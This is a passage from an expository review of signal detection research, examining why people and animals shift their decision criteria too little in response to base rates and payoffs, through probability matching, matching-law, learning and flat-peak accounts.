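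The drops in d′ give a rough estimate of how much of the shortfall wobble could explain. If wobble caused the whole drop and was normally distributed, correcting for it would raise α to about 1.0–1.1 for probabilities, eliminating the shortfall even against the stated odds. For rewards, α would rise only to about 0.33–0.47. For an observer who was optimal on average to have an α of a third, the wobble would need a σ of about 1.4, which would cut d′ by 42%, but d′ fell by less than 10% with reward cues.

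These estimates mix means with medians, and the drop in d′ was an unreliable measure for individuals. The estimates also depend on how the criterion varies from trial to trial. Zheng and colleagues mention inattention to the cue as a possible source of this noise. Someone with a d′ of 1 who used the optimal criterion on three quarters of trials and ignored the cue on the rest would have a measured α of 0.59, without ever using an intermediate criterion. Ignoring reward cues on about 60% of trials would produce an α close to the observed one and barely reduce d′, but it would be a real failure to use the payoffs rather than a measurement error.

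### The right rule with the wrong curves

People could also work out the optimal beta correctly but misjudge which evidence reaches it. Michael Kubovy proposed this in 1977, and *A reply to Dusoir* (Kubovy, 1978) set out the argument more clearly. Observers form their idea of the two curves during training, usually with equal base rates and payoffs. If they think the curves' tails are thinner than they really are, evidence for or against a signal will seem stronger than it is.

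Now the experimenter makes signals appear on 25% of trials. The observer correctly calculates that the likelihood ratio at the criterion should be 3, which requires no knowledge of the curves, and then places the criterion where the ratio seems to be 3. If d′ is 1 and the observer thinks each curve is only 80% as wide as it really is, the criterion will be at 0.70. The true likelihood ratio at that point is about 2, and the optimal criterion is 1.10, so α is 0.64.

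Kubovy tested this by having 12 people estimate probabilities from numbers. Their estimates were too high when the true probability was high and too low when it was low, as the explanation requires. On some trials, they also saw an estimate generated by the experimenter. Dusoir suspected that people had reacted against these estimates, which could have produced the same pattern. Kubovy replied that people had moved towards them. When estimates shifted, the median proportion that shifted towards the experimenter's figure was 69%.

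Dusoir's other, more serious objection was that if people have one mistaken idea of the curves, they should under-adjust equally to base rates and payoffs that call for the same beta. Kubovy agreed that a difference would count against his explanation, but thought the three early observers were too few and too inconsistent to settle it. The data from Zheng and colleagues are much stronger, because the same people fell much further short for rewards than for probabilities even though the optimal beta was 3 for both. For Kubovy's explanation to fit these data, people would have to think the curves were 87% of their true width when following probability cues and 58% when following reward cues, so it could account for part of the shortfall but not for the difference between the two.

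The experimenter may also assume the wrong shape for the evidence distributions. Maloney and Thomas examined the link between distributional assumptions and observed conservatism in 1991. For example, a logistic curve looks much like a normal curve but has heavier tails. If the evidence followed two logistic curves, an ideal observer with an optimal beta of 3 would have an apparent α of about 0.81 under the normal formulas. The error would be equally large for a strict and a lenient criterion, so comparing the two wouldn't remove it. It would also be the same for base rates and payoffs, and far too small to explain an α of a third.

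Experimenters can avoid much of this guesswork by choosing the distributions themselves. In *A comparison of recognition memory to numerical decision* (Healy and Kubovy, 1977), people judged whether a five-digit number represented the height of a man or a woman, and they shifted their beta in the predicted direction when the base rates changed. Maddox and Bohil also controlled how their shapes varied, and in most of their later experiments people adjusted too little.

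The finding that people shift their criteria at all doesn't seem to depend on one formula either. In *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice*, Kornbrot reanalysed discrimination data that Balakrishnan published in 1999 and found that participants controlled their bias by every measure but one.

### Which odds should people have used?

In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the probability cues had a stated accuracy of 75% but were right only 66% of the time. The typical shift in participants' criteria would have been optimal for a cue that was right about 68% to 70% of the time, so it was too small for the stated accuracy but slightly too large for the true one.

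Without feedback, participants had little chance to discover the true figure, so the stated odds remain the fairer standard. But mild distrust of those odds would be enough to explain the shortfall. Someone who thought there was a three-in-four chance that the cue worked as described, and a one-in-four chance that it was useless, would expect it to be right 69% of the time. Rahnev and Denison similarly argue that people who have to learn the base rate during an experiment will adjust too little if they start out expecting equal base rates and remain unsure.

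None of this applies to the reward cues, which were accurate. The two sides were equally likely, so participants had no hidden frequency to learn or distrust. Yet they placed their criteria as if one side were worth only about 1.4 to 1.6 times as much as the other.

### Is "optimal" the right question?

Rahnev and Denison argue that researchers should stop asking whether people are optimal, because the answer depends on what counts as part of the task. If people may bring their own beliefs and goals, almost any behavior can be optimal, even closing their eyes and answering at random, since they then have no information to use. If people must adopt the experimenter's beliefs and goals, they may fail because of lifelong habits that they can't set aside for an hour-long experiment. A third option is to judge people only on what they can control, but researchers often can't tell what that includes.

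For any combination of decision rule, payoffs and account of the evidence, some set of prior beliefs makes the rule optimal, so a researcher who may choose the beliefs afterwards can always explain a shortfall away. Rahnev and Denison would prefer that researchers build models of the whole decision, including the evidence, beliefs, goals and rule, and test each part in new experiments. They still consider optimal performance a useful comparison within such a model. In a commentary on their review, Talis Bachmann agreed that specific models were needed but doubted that any general one could succeed, because people differ too much.

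An α of 0.6 could come from people imagining distributions with thin tails, from a criterion that varies from trial to trial, or from a cue that people sometimes ignore. Even a change in what people see can look like a change of criterion. In *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, Witt, Taylor and colleagues simulated a visual illusion in which arrow-like tails make a line look longer or shorter. The simulated observers never changed the length at which they would call a line long, but the illusion shifted their measured c and left d′ unchanged.

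These checks weaken the evidence that people under-adjust to base rates, but don't eliminate it. An α of about three quarters, as in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, could reflect a little distrust or an unsteady criterion. The early observers' 35% to 38% is much harder to explain this way, because their criteria would have to have varied about 1.3 times as much as the evidence. The shortfall for rewards is the most secure result. Any remaining explanation must account for why the same people, looking at the same dots, respond so much less to a threefold reward than to threefold odds.

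## Do people match their answers to the frequencies?

People would respond much more to odds than to rewards if they gave each answer about as often as it is correct. Psychologists call this probability matching, and they know it best from guessing games. *Probability Matching as a Computational Strategy Used in Perception* gives the example of a light that is green on 70% of trials and blue on the rest. Always predicting green would be right 70% of the time, but people often predict green on about 70% of trials and blue on about 30%, which is right only about 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

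In 1970, Thomas and Legge proposed that observers in detection tasks also match, by placing the criterion so that they say "yes" as often as signals occur. According to Dusoir's *Treatments of bias in detection and recognition models* (1975), they were unwilling to assume that observers, especially beginners who get no feedback, know enough to work out a beta. Matching requires only a rough idea of how common signals are.

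### What matching predicts

An observer who says "yes" as often as signals occur must make as many false alarms as misses, because "yes" answers are hits plus false alarms and signals are hits plus misses. In the worked example, with a d′ of 1 and signals on 25% of trials, this happens at a criterion of 0.48 and a beta of 1.6, where each kind of error occurs on about 12% of trials. The optimal criterion is 1.10 and the optimal beta is 3, so a matching observer has an α of 0.44. Matching lowers accuracy only slightly, from the optimal 77.7% to 75.4%.

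An observer could come to match the frequencies without counting anything. If the criterion moves a small fixed step towards lenient after every miss and an equal step towards strict after every false alarm, it will drift until the two errors are equally common, and the observer will then say "yes" as often as signals occur.

If half the trials have a signal, an observer who matches answers to frequencies says "yes" half the time, which puts the criterion at neutral whether a hit earns one cent or a hundred. Pure matching therefore predicts no adjustment to payoffs and some under-adjustment to base rates.

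People could also match at random, trial by trial. If the evidence on a trial made a signal 70% likely, they would say "yes" with 70% probability. These probabilities average out to the base rate, so the observer in the worked example would still say "yes" on 25% of trials, but would make many more mistakes. Accuracy would be 69%, about the same as for someone who ignored the base rate and used the neutral criterion. Measured d′ would fall to about half its true value, and α would appear to be 0.26.

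*Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* rules out this random kind of matching for expert observers, but not for inexperienced ones. *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability* compares two tasks. In one, people sorted stimuli into two categories, and in the other, they set the criterion explicitly. They adjusted too little in both, and the shortfall was significantly larger when they sorted. Mistaken beliefs about the base rate or the curves should have affected both tasks equally, but people can answer at random only when they choose between categories. Random matching might therefore explain the extra shortfall in sorting, but not the shortfall that remained when people set the criterion themselves.

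### The heights of men and women

Healy and Kubovy removed most of the uncertainty about perception and memory by giving participants heights as five-digit numbers, in tenths of a millimetre, and asking whether each belonged to a man or a woman. In the 1977 version, women averaged about 1.63 metres and men about 1.80, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, so the heights overlapped. Before each block, the computer displayed how many of the 40 heights belonged to men, and participants had to repeat this correctly before starting. They got feedback after every answer.

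The 12 participants shifted their criteria about half as far as matching predicts. Their average beta was 1.26 when half the heights were men's and 1.65 when a quarter were, where the optimum was 3. The 1.65 is close to the beta of about 1.7 that matching predicts for their average d′ of 1.18 in those blocks, but matching also predicts a beta of 1 with equal base rates. On a log scale, participants therefore shifted by about 0.27 between the two conditions, compared with 0.53 under matching and 1.10 under the optimum.

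Healy and Kubovy gave another 12 people a memory test with similar numbers and the same base rates. Their average beta was 1.36 when half the numbers were old and 1.35 when a quarter were. They knew the base rates and got the same feedback, but they neither matched their answers to the frequencies nor moved beta towards the optimum.

In 1981, Healy and Kubovy set d′ at 1 and varied the base rates, the payoffs or both. Each person took part in several conditions. To vary the payoffs, they changed only the rewards for correct answers and did not penalize mistakes. Participants placed their criteria between neutral and the optimum in all three kinds of condition. Their criteria were consistently closer to the optimum when base rates were unequal than when payoffs were, even though the optimal criterion was the same.

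Matching explains why people shift their criterion too little when base rates are unequal, and it correctly predicts that they respond more to base rates than to payoffs. But it also predicts a neutral criterion when only the payoffs are unequal, and participants shifted theirs. A later reanalysis by Stevenson and colleagues also found some support for the idea that people combine base rates and payoffs independently, as the ideal observer does, whereas an observer who matched would have no payoff effect to combine.

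### Does matching fit other experiments?

In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, reward cues moved people's criteria, which would not happen if people only matched their answers to the frequencies. Probability cues moved the criteria further than matching would. At the participants' levels of sensitivity, matching the stated odds would have moved the criterion by 0.42 to 0.46, but the median shifts were between 0.55 and 0.75.

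Matching fits the results better in the memory experiment by Kantner and colleagues in which the figures were almost impossible to tell apart. In blocks where 70% of the figures were old, someone who matched would have been right about 60% of the time, and participants were right about as often, with or without feedback. Yet in the follow-up experiment, participants shifted as far for payoffs as for base rates.

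Older studies that tested matching directly are hard to interpret. Dusoir found that some of the supporting evidence came from experiments in which signals and non-signals were equally common. Saying "yes" half the time in such an experiment fits matching, but it also fits a neutral criterion and optimal beta. Parks's 1966 memory data fitted matching when the base rate varied, but he analysed only group averages. Creelman and Donaldson tested two people on judgements of line length at 11 base rates, from 5% to 95%. Both participants departed systematically from matching when the lines were hard to tell apart and the stakes were low.

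Thomas and Legge relied on two listeners tested at five base rates. One was erratic, with hit rates that differed by 0.2 between two sessions at the same base rate. The other was more biased than matching predicts in seven of eight sessions. Dusoir also pointed to experiments in which, depending on what people knew about the base rate and whether they got feedback, they said "yes" either more or less often as signals became more common. Any simple matching rule can hold only under some of those conditions.

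### Adding payoffs to the rule

Thomas and Legge had a version of their rule for payoffs. It multiplies the base rate by a factor k to give the share of "yes" answers:

Share of "yes" answers = k × base rate

k = 2 × (stake on signal trials) / (stake on signal trials + stake on no-signal trials)

The stake is the amount an observer wins for a correct answer and loses for a wrong one. With equal stakes, k is 1 and the rule is ordinary matching. With equal base rates, observers match their answers to the stakes instead, so the share of "yes" answers equals the signal trials' share of the money at stake.

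This version fitted the payoff data from Green and Swets's observer, but Galanter and Holman's data contradicted it. When 25 times as much was at stake on signal trials, observers should have said "yes" on 96% of trials under the rule, but they said it on fewer than 90%. Dusoir found that none of the four observers shifted far enough across all the payoff schemes.

The formula also predicts a larger shift for payoffs than for base rates, the opposite of what is usually found. For someone with a d′ of 1, it gives an α of 0.69 for a three-to-one ratio of stakes and 0.44 for a three-to-one ratio of base rates. If signals appear on 75% of trials and also carry three times the stakes, the observer would have to say "yes" on 112.5% of trials.

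The idea that people partly match and partly respond to payoffs could fit almost any criterion between neutral and optimal. Even pure matching is hard to distinguish from other compromises. In the worked example, an observer who matches has a criterion of 0.48, and one who shifts halfway from neutral to the optimum has a criterion of 0.55. The standard error of a measured criterion is about 0.06 after 600 trials, so even a session that long would often be too short to tell them apart.

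Changing the difficulty would be more informative. With signals on 25% of trials, matching predicts these criteria:

| d′ | Matching criterion | Optimal criterion | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 2.20 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 1.10 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

Someone who always covers the same fraction of the distance would have the same α in every row. A rising α wouldn't prove matching, though, because the shape of the expected-gain curve could also make α rise. In memory tests, people might instead estimate the strongest and weakest memories they are likely to encounter and put the criterion somewhere between them. Kantner and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that favoured this "range model" over probability matching.

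### Matching rewards instead of frequencies

Research on animals suggests a different kind of matching, one that takes payoffs into account. In *Rational Choice Theory*, Herrnstein describes the matching law, under which animals and people settle into a pattern where every option they use earns the same average reward per unit of effort or time. This means that the share of responses to an option equals the share of rewards that come from it.

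Newell, van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues point out that the matching law doesn't predict probability matching in simple guessing games. If green comes up on 70% of trials, someone who predicts it 70% of the time gets about 84% of their rewards from green, so their choices don't match their rewards. Predicting green every time satisfies the law, because all the choices and all the rewards are then green.

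Animals often depart from strict matching, so researchers use a more flexible version, the generalized matching law. Koß, de la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law*, write it for two responses as:

log(response ratio) = a × log(reward ratio) + log b

Here b is a constant bias towards one response, and a is the animal's sensitivity to reward. In strict matching, a equals 1. When a is below 1, responses are less lopsided than rewards, which researchers call under-matching.

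Davison and Tustin extended the law to stimuli that are hard to tell apart. They applied it to each stimulus separately and added a term for how easily the animal can distinguish the two. Averaging their two equations removes that term. For an observer with no constant bias and the same a for both stimuli, this leaves:

½ × [ln(hits / misses) + ln(false alarms / correct rejections)] = a × ln(rewarded "yes" answers / rewarded "no" answers)

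If every correct answer earns the same reward, the last ratio is hits to correct rejections. A probability matcher makes as many misses as false alarms, so those terms cancel and a is exactly 0.5. When a is 1, "yes" and "no" answers are equally likely to be right. In the worked example, that takes the criterion well past the optimum:

| | a | Criterion | "Yes" answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
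| Probability matching | 0.50 | 0.48 | 25.0% | 75.4% |
| Optimal | 0.82 | 1.10 | 11.0% | 77.7% |
| Strict reward matching | 1.00 | 1.89 | 2.7% | 76.4% |

Under-matching is therefore different from under-adjustment. The ideal observer in this example under-matches, and an observer with a = 0.9 would under-match but still shift too far. Koß and colleagues note that animals sometimes shift further than is optimal when the two responses have different chances of reward.

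McCarthy and Davison tested the effects of rewards and stimulus frequencies separately. When they fixed the ratio of rewards that animals received for the two responses and changed how often each stimulus appeared, the animals' response ratios stayed the same, as the Davison–Tustin law predicts. When they fixed the stimulus frequencies and changed the reward ratio, the response ratios followed the reward ratio.

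The law does not solve the main puzzle about people, though. Threefold odds and a threefold chance of reward have the same effect on the equation, so with a single value of a, people should place the criterion in the same spot in both cases. In McCarthy and Davison's animals, a was lower when the experimenters varied rewards than in another experiment that varied stimulus frequencies, but the two experiments also differed in how rewards were delivered. When rewards varied, the animals could not alter the reward ratio by changing their choices, and Koß and colleagues think this lack of control explains the lower sensitivity.

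### Learning from one trial to the next

The matching law describes behaviour after learning has settled, but not how an animal gets there. Psychologists already had models in which an observer adjusts the criterion after each trial, but these don't settle where animals do. Koß and colleagues built a model that updates the criterion after each trial's feedback and eventually obeys the Davison–Tustin law, as animals do. It fitted data from an earlier animal experiment well.

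de la Cuesta-Ferrer, Koß and colleagues (2025), in *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making*, asked which outcomes animals learn from. In one of their models, a reward shifts the criterion so that the rewarded response becomes more likely. In another, a missing reward makes the unrewarded response less likely, much like the error-correcting rule that leads to probability matching. A third model learns from both. All three include a leak, which pulls the criterion back towards neutral on every trial. Without it, an animal that learned only from rewards would end up making the same response every time.

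The researchers trained four rats to sort high and low chords by poking their noses into one of two ports. Each session had about 500 trials, and each condition usually lasted ten sessions. Two of the conditions, "rich" and "lean", had the same optimal criterion, but the lean one offered half as much reward for the same behaviour. The proportion of high chords also differed. In one version, it was 50% in the rich condition and 75% in the lean one.

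In this design, probability matching and reward maximization predict clearly different criteria. With the stimulus positions in the researchers' illustration, the best criterion is about −0.4 in both conditions, but an animal that matched probabilities would shift its criterion from −0.5 in the rich condition to −1.0 in the lean one. The rats used criteria that maximized reward in every condition. They learned from receiving rewards but not from missing them, and a model based on the same principles also fitted data from pigeons.

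But the simplest reward-learning model needed changes. Its criterion depends on how strongly rewards pull it away from neutral compared with the leak. In the worked example, if the model is tuned to settle at the optimum of 1.10, halving every reward rate would bring the criterion back to about 0.41, even though the optimum hasn't moved. The animals' criteria depended on relative rather than total rewards, so de la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues made the model sensitive to relative reward rates, and also to how uncertain the stimulus was on each trial. Over time, the revised model's behaviour resembles the matching law.

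A leak towards neutral could also explain why people under-adjust, but only if the leak is stronger in people than in rats, or if people learn less from rewards. Practice may also matter, since the rats had roughly 5,000 trials in each condition, while Locke's participants had 700. Learning from feedback need not lead to any kind of matching. *An Adaptive Approach to Human Decision Making* (Busemeyer and Myung, 1992) describes a "hill-climbing" model in which people move the criterion, keep going in the same direction if their payoff rises and turn back if it falls. Myung proved that, under certain conditions on the learning rate and the payoffs, the average criterion in this model converges on the optimum.

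## Do people stop adjusting because little is left to gain?

People who keep adjusting their criterion in whichever direction raises their earnings should eventually reach the best one, but earnings barely change near the best criterion, so someone who stops short of it loses very little. Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards made this argument in a 1973 technical report, *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, which they later published as a journal article (1982). They treat payoffs as instructions. An experimenter who pays three cents for a hit and one cent for a correct rejection is asking people to be lenient, and is counting on self-interest to make them comply. But they call these instructions "rather feeble", because people who ignore them still earn nearly as much as people who follow them.

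### The flat top of the curve

Von Winterfeldt and Edwards borrowed two characters from Aesop: an ant that wants the money and works out the best response, and a grasshopper that doesn't care. Payoffs can control behaviour only if the ant earns substantially more than the grasshopper, and in most perceptual experiments it doesn't. With equal base rates and payoffs, they estimated that setting the criterion one standard deviation from its best position costs about 10% of expected earnings or less, though the exact figure reaches about 12% when d′ is a little under 2. A criterion that wobbles enough to lower measured d′ by 30% reduces earnings by less than 10%, so people have little reason to hold it still.

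The same thing happens in the worked example, where d′ is 1, signals appear on 25% of trials and the payoffs are equal. The last column shows how many percentage points of accuracy the observer would gain by making the criterion another 0.1 standard deviations stricter.

| Adjustment fraction (α) | Criterion | Correct answers | Share of available gain | Gain from the next 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
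| 0 (neutral) | 0 | 69.1% | 0% | 1.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.27 | 73.3% | 48% | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 76.0% | 79% | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.82 | 77.4% | 96% | 0.2 |
| 1 (optimal) | 1.10 | 77.7% | 100% | 0.0 |
| 1.5 | 1.65 | 76.9% | 91% | −0.2 |

Half the shift earns about four fifths of the available gain. The reason is in the formula for the slope of the expected-gain curve, which with equal payoffs is:

Slope = P(signal) × height of the signal curve at the criterion × (optimal β / β − 1)

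The last factor shrinks to zero as β approaches its optimal value. Near that value, the loss grows roughly with the square of the distance from it, so halving the distance removes about three quarters of the loss.

The remaining gain is also hard to notice. An observer at the halfway criterion and one at the optimum would give different answers on only 12% of trials, and the optimal observer would be right on 57% of those. In a session of 600 trials, the optimal observer would get about 11 more answers right. Someone who tried each criterion in turn would need about 4,500 trials with each before the difference in accuracy was twice its standard error. About 200 trials with each would be enough to tell the optimum from the neutral criterion.

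None of this proves that flatness affects behaviour, and von Winterfeldt and Edwards admitted they could not cite experiments showing that it did. Most studies had not separated the effects of the gain curve from the perceptual effects they were designed to measure.

### Learning from earnings

A flat peak matters only to people who find their criterion by trying different ones and watching what they earn, because anyone who can calculate where the peak is can set their criterion there directly. The argument therefore needs an account of how that search works.

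In the hill-climbing model of Busemeyer and Myung, the observer compares the last two criteria, θ₁ (the more recent) and θ₂, and the payoffs they produced, v₁ and v₂:

h = (v₁ − v₂) × (θ₁ − θ₂)

New criterion = θ₁ + λ × m(h) + (1 − λ) × ε

If a stricter criterion was followed by a higher payoff, h is positive and the criterion becomes stricter again. If the payoff fell, h is negative and the criterion becomes more lenient. The function m limits the size of this step, and λ sets the balance between it and ε, a step in a random direction. The random steps make the observer less likely to get stuck on a minor peak.

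A single payoff gives the observer very little information about how good a criterion is. In the worked example, the observer compares one trial at the neutral criterion with one trial at a criterion 0.1 stricter. When only one of the two answers is right, it comes from the stricter criterion about 52% of the time. Halfway to the optimum, the same comparison favours the stricter criterion only about 51% of the time. These comparisons are mostly noise, and they guide the observer towards the optimum less and less as the observer approaches it.

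Busemeyer and Myung tested the model on 36 students who played the part of physicians diagnosing a disease from a test score. Before each trial, the students explicitly set a criterion between −50 and 50. The computer used it to diagnose 1, 3 or 15 patients, then reported the results and the winnings. The neutral criterion was 0 and the optimal one was about 18. Under one payoff scheme, the expected winnings per patient were about 40 points at neutral, 62 halfway to the optimum and 68 at the optimum. But the outcome for a single patient could range from a loss of 400 to a gain of 200, with a standard deviation of nearly 150, which would easily hide the 6-point difference between halfway and the optimum.

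With one patient per trial, students had their criterion on the correct side of neutral on 63% of the last 100 trials, compared with 91% with 3 patients and 87% with 15. A second payoff scheme had the same optimum, but its largest prize was for the diagnosis students should have made less often. Under this scheme, criteria drifted the wrong way with one patient per trial and were on the correct side only 39% of the time, compared with 84% with 3 patients and 94% with 15. An alternative model, in which people respond only to their errors and what those errors cost, predicts no difference between the two schemes.

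People do adjust their criteria in response to their earnings, and they do so better when there is less noise. But Busemeyer and Myung counted any criterion on the correct side of neutral as correct, because all of them earned nearly the same amount. Their figures therefore don't show how far short of the optimum the students stopped.

They also doubted that flatness adequately explains poor performance, since the explanation doesn't specify how steep a curve has to be or how much training people need. Myung's proof adds to that doubt. If the average criterion in the hill-climbing model converges on the optimum under suitable conditions, a flat peak slows learning but doesn't cause a permanent shortfall.

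In Ido Erev's 1998 "cutoff reinforcement learning" model, the observer learns by reinforcement rather than hill-climbing. Each possible cut-off has a strength, and on each trial the observer picks one with a probability proportional to its strength. The payoff then strengthens that cut-off and, to a lesser extent, its neighbours. In the worked example, cut-offs of 0.55, 1.10 and 1.65 would give correct responses on 76.0%, 77.7% and 76.9% of trials, so none would become much stronger than the others and the observer would go on using a wide range. If the cut-offs lie evenly on both sides of neutral and start out equally strong, the average chosen cut-off starts at neutral and moves towards the optimum as the better ones gain strength, but could stay short of it for a long time.

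### A sharper peak

If people stop adjusting where the curve flattens, they should get closer to the optimum when the peak is sharper. Bohil and Maddox tested this in 2001, and said nobody had done so before. With equal base rates and payoffs, the peak is sharpest when d′ is about 2, and flatter when the task is easier or harder. They compared a d′ of 1 with a d′ of 2.16.

Eight people judged whether a dot on a screen belonged to category A or B. The positions of the dots in each category followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 42 pixels. The centres of the curves were 42 pixels apart in the harder task and 90 in the easier one, so the categories overlapped in both.

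Everyone first practised with equal base rates and payoffs until they were close to the best possible accuracy. They then did one session in each of five conditions at both levels of difficulty. Before each session, they did at least 60 more practice trials with equal base rates and payoffs. The session itself had 480 trials with feedback and 120 without. In the base-rate condition, one category was three times as common as the other, and every correct answer earned two cents. In the payoff condition, the categories were equally common, but a correct answer earned three cents for one category and one cent for the other.

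Bohil and Maddox used the trials without feedback to estimate a beta for each person in each condition. The table gives the median betas, calculated on a log scale, and the adjustment fractions they imply.

| Condition | Optimal beta | Median beta, d′ = 1 | α | Median beta, d′ = 2.16 | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates 3 to 1 | 3 | 2.4 | 0.79 | 2.8 | 0.93 |
| Payoffs 3 to 1 | 3 | 1.4 | 0.32 | 2.3 | 0.74 |
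| Both, favouring the same category | 9 | 3.1 | 0.52 | 5.2 | 0.75 |

In every row, the median is closer to the optimum in the easier task. But people varied widely. One reached a beta of 66 in the harder task when the optimum was 9, and two of the eight people in the harder task and three in the easier one went past the optimum for base rates alone. In the two remaining conditions, base rates and payoffs cancelled out, so a neutral criterion was optimal. Most people still leaned towards the more common category, as they would if they responded more to base rates than to payoffs.

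Participants also earned a higher percentage of the maximum in the easier task, and Bohil and Maddox took the results as support for the flat-peak explanation. They suggested that earlier studies might have exaggerated how badly people use base rates and payoffs because so many had set d′ at 1.

They then tested a stricter version of the hypothesis, in which each person keeps moving the criterion until the slope of the gain curve falls to a value that is the same for both levels of difficulty. This model fitted better for six of the eight people than one in which difficulty had no effect on the criterion.

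### Steeper on which scale?

These results are weaker support than they seem, because some of the improvement would have happened even if people ignored the gain curve. With an optimal beta of 3, someone who always moves half the distance from neutral to the optimum ends up 0.55 standard deviations short of it when d′ is 1, but only 0.25 short when d′ is 2.16, because the optimum itself is closer to neutral. Their earnings rise from 97.7% to 99.3% of the maximum. Both measures improve in the easier task even though α is the same.

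A better test is whether α rises, though the flat-peak hypothesis does not clearly predict that it should. If the horizontal axis is the criterion in standard deviations, the curve for a d′ of 2.16 bends about 2.2 times as sharply near its peak as the curve for a d′ of 1. If the axis is the logarithm of beta, the curve for the easier task (d′ of 2.16) is instead about 2.1 times flatter, because a given change in log beta requires a smaller movement of the criterion when d′ is larger.

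The hypothesis therefore requires that people search in steps along the stimulus itself, which in this experiment would mean moving an imaginary line across the screen by some number of pixels. This seems reasonable, since people could see where the dots were but could not see likelihood ratios directly. The standard deviation was also 42 pixels in both tasks, so a step of a given number of pixels was the same number of standard deviations in each.

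Even on that scale, the easier task's curve is steeper only in places. At the neutral criterion, where people began, accuracy initially rises at a rate of 11.1 percentage points per standard deviation of movement when d′ is 2.16, compared with 17.6 when d′ is 1. The total gain from neutral to the optimum is also smaller in the easier task, at 2.7 points instead of 8.6. Moving the criterion matters less there because the evidence is already enough to decide most cases.

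As a result, stopping at a fixed slope brings people closer to the optimum in standard deviations, but it doesn't raise α. Someone who moved halfway to the optimum when d′ was 1 would stop at a slope of 7.3 points per standard deviation. When d′ is 2.16, the curve flattens to that slope at a criterion of 0.16, where α is only 0.32. People who stop much closer to the peak would have almost the same α in both tasks under this rule.

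For payoffs, the median α in the experiment rose from 0.32 in the harder task to 0.74 in the easier one. A person who stopped adjusting at an α of 0.32 in the harder task, and stopped at the same slope in the easier one, would barely move from the neutral criterion. Something other than the slope must have brought people closer to the optimum. It may be that moving to the optimal criterion for payoffs lowers accuracy less in an easy task. The rise for base rates, from 0.79 to 0.93, is less certain, because on the log-beta scale only three of the eight people were closer to the optimum in the easier task.

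Bohil and Maddox recognised that people might instead do better whenever high scores are easier to get. They proposed adding a third condition with a d′ of 3, where scores would be even higher but the peak less sharp than at a d′ of 2. If flatness matters, people should be closest to the optimum when d′ is 2.

Better feedback also seems to help, even though it doesn't change the gain curve. In *Feedback effects on cost–benefit learning in perceptual categorization*, Maddox and Bohil compared two kinds of feedback in a task with unequal payoffs. One was based on each stimulus's true category, which nobody could get right on every trial, and the other on the ideal observer's answer. Performance improved from block to block with feedback based on the ideal observer, but stayed fairly stable with feedback based on the true category. People who stopped improving with true-category feedback may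 therefore still have been able to learn, but lacked a clear enough signal of where to set their criterion.

### Watching the criterion move

In most experiments, researchers have to infer the criterion from hundreds of answers, so they can't see whether it has stopped changing. In *Suboptimal Criterion Learning in Static and Dynamic Environments*, Norton, Fleming and colleagues (2017) had participants show their criterion directly in one of two tasks. Participants saw tilted ellipses from two overlapping categories, green and red, with the green ones tilted further clockwise on average. In one task, they sorted black ellipses into the two categories. In the other, they turned a line to the angle they thought best separated the categories. An ellipse then appeared in its true colour, and they scored a point if it was on the correct side of the line.

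Ten people did both tasks for 600 trials each while the categories stayed fixed. A second group of ten, including five people from the first, did both tasks while the centres of the categories drifted at random from trial to trial. The experimenters set d′ at 1 for each person. The categories were equally common and the payoffs equal, so the best criterion was always midway between the two centres.

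When the categories were fixed, people converged on the right criterion on average but kept moving around it. The line they set was typically 6.9 degrees away from the optimum, while the standard deviation of each category was 10 degrees. For someone with average eyesight, errors of that size would reduce the score from about 72% to 68%. Some of the error was probably clumsiness, because people who only had to copy the angle of a line were also off by about 7 degrees. But the criterion people set also followed the ellipses they had just seen.

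Norton and colleagues compared five models of how people learned. When the categories are fixed, old examples are as informative as new ones, so an ideal learner would weight them equally. The model that fitted best overall gives older examples progressively less weight. It estimates the centre of each category from this weighted average and puts the criterion midway between the two estimates. The weights faded so fast that only the last few examples of each category had much influence. When the categories drifted, people followed them with a lag of one to four trials. In the line-setting task with drifting categories, a different model did better, one that leaves the criterion unchanged after a correct answer and moves it part of the way towards the ellipse after a mistake.

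People kept adjusting their criteria after hundreds of trials, in ways that lost them points. Under the flat-peak hypothesis, they would have stopped once further improvement became too small to notice. A flat peak does help to explain why these adjustments lost them so little.

Norton and colleagues say that their results don't explain under-adjustment, and the experiment couldn't have shown any because the neutral criterion was optimal throughout. But their learning models can be used to work out what would happen if base rates were unequal. Someone who always puts the criterion midway between the two category averages will stay at neutral whatever the base rates are. In the worked example, someone who moved the criterion a small part of the way towards each misjudged stimulus would settle at about 0.35, where the shifts from occasional large misses balance the shifts from false alarms.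 That gives an α of about 0.32, which more practice would not raise. Unequal payoffs would have no effect, because the rule doesn't take account of how much each answer pays.

Learning can therefore end too soon even without a flat peak. In the model by Koß and colleagues, the learning rule makes each step towards a more extreme criterion smaller than the last, whatever the shape of the gain curve. In *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability*, people did the same kind of line-setting task with changing base rates and a d′ of 1.5, and still adjusted too little even though they could see their criterion.

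### What flatness can't explain

The biggest difficulty for the hypothesis is that people adjust more to base rates than to payoffs. In the base-rate condition of Bohil and Maddox's experiment, one category was three times as common as the other and every correct answer paid two cents. In the payoff condition, the categories were equally common, but correct answers paid three cents for one and one cent for the other. One category accounted for three quarters of the available money in both conditions, so the gain curves were identical, with a maximum of $1.87 per 120 trials when d′ was 1. People who stopped adjusting because the curve was flat would have stopped at the same criterion in both conditions, but the median α was 0.79 for base rates and 0.32 for payoffs.

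Von Winterfeldt and Edwards thought flatness could explain this kind of gap. In an unpublished 1966 experiment, Ulehla and Schmaltz had found that base rates affected people's criteria more than payoffs did. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards argued that changing the payoffs only moves the optimum, whereas changing the base rates also changes how flat the curve is around it. This difference could matter when an experimenter hasn't matched the stakes, but it can't explain a gap when the two curves are the same.

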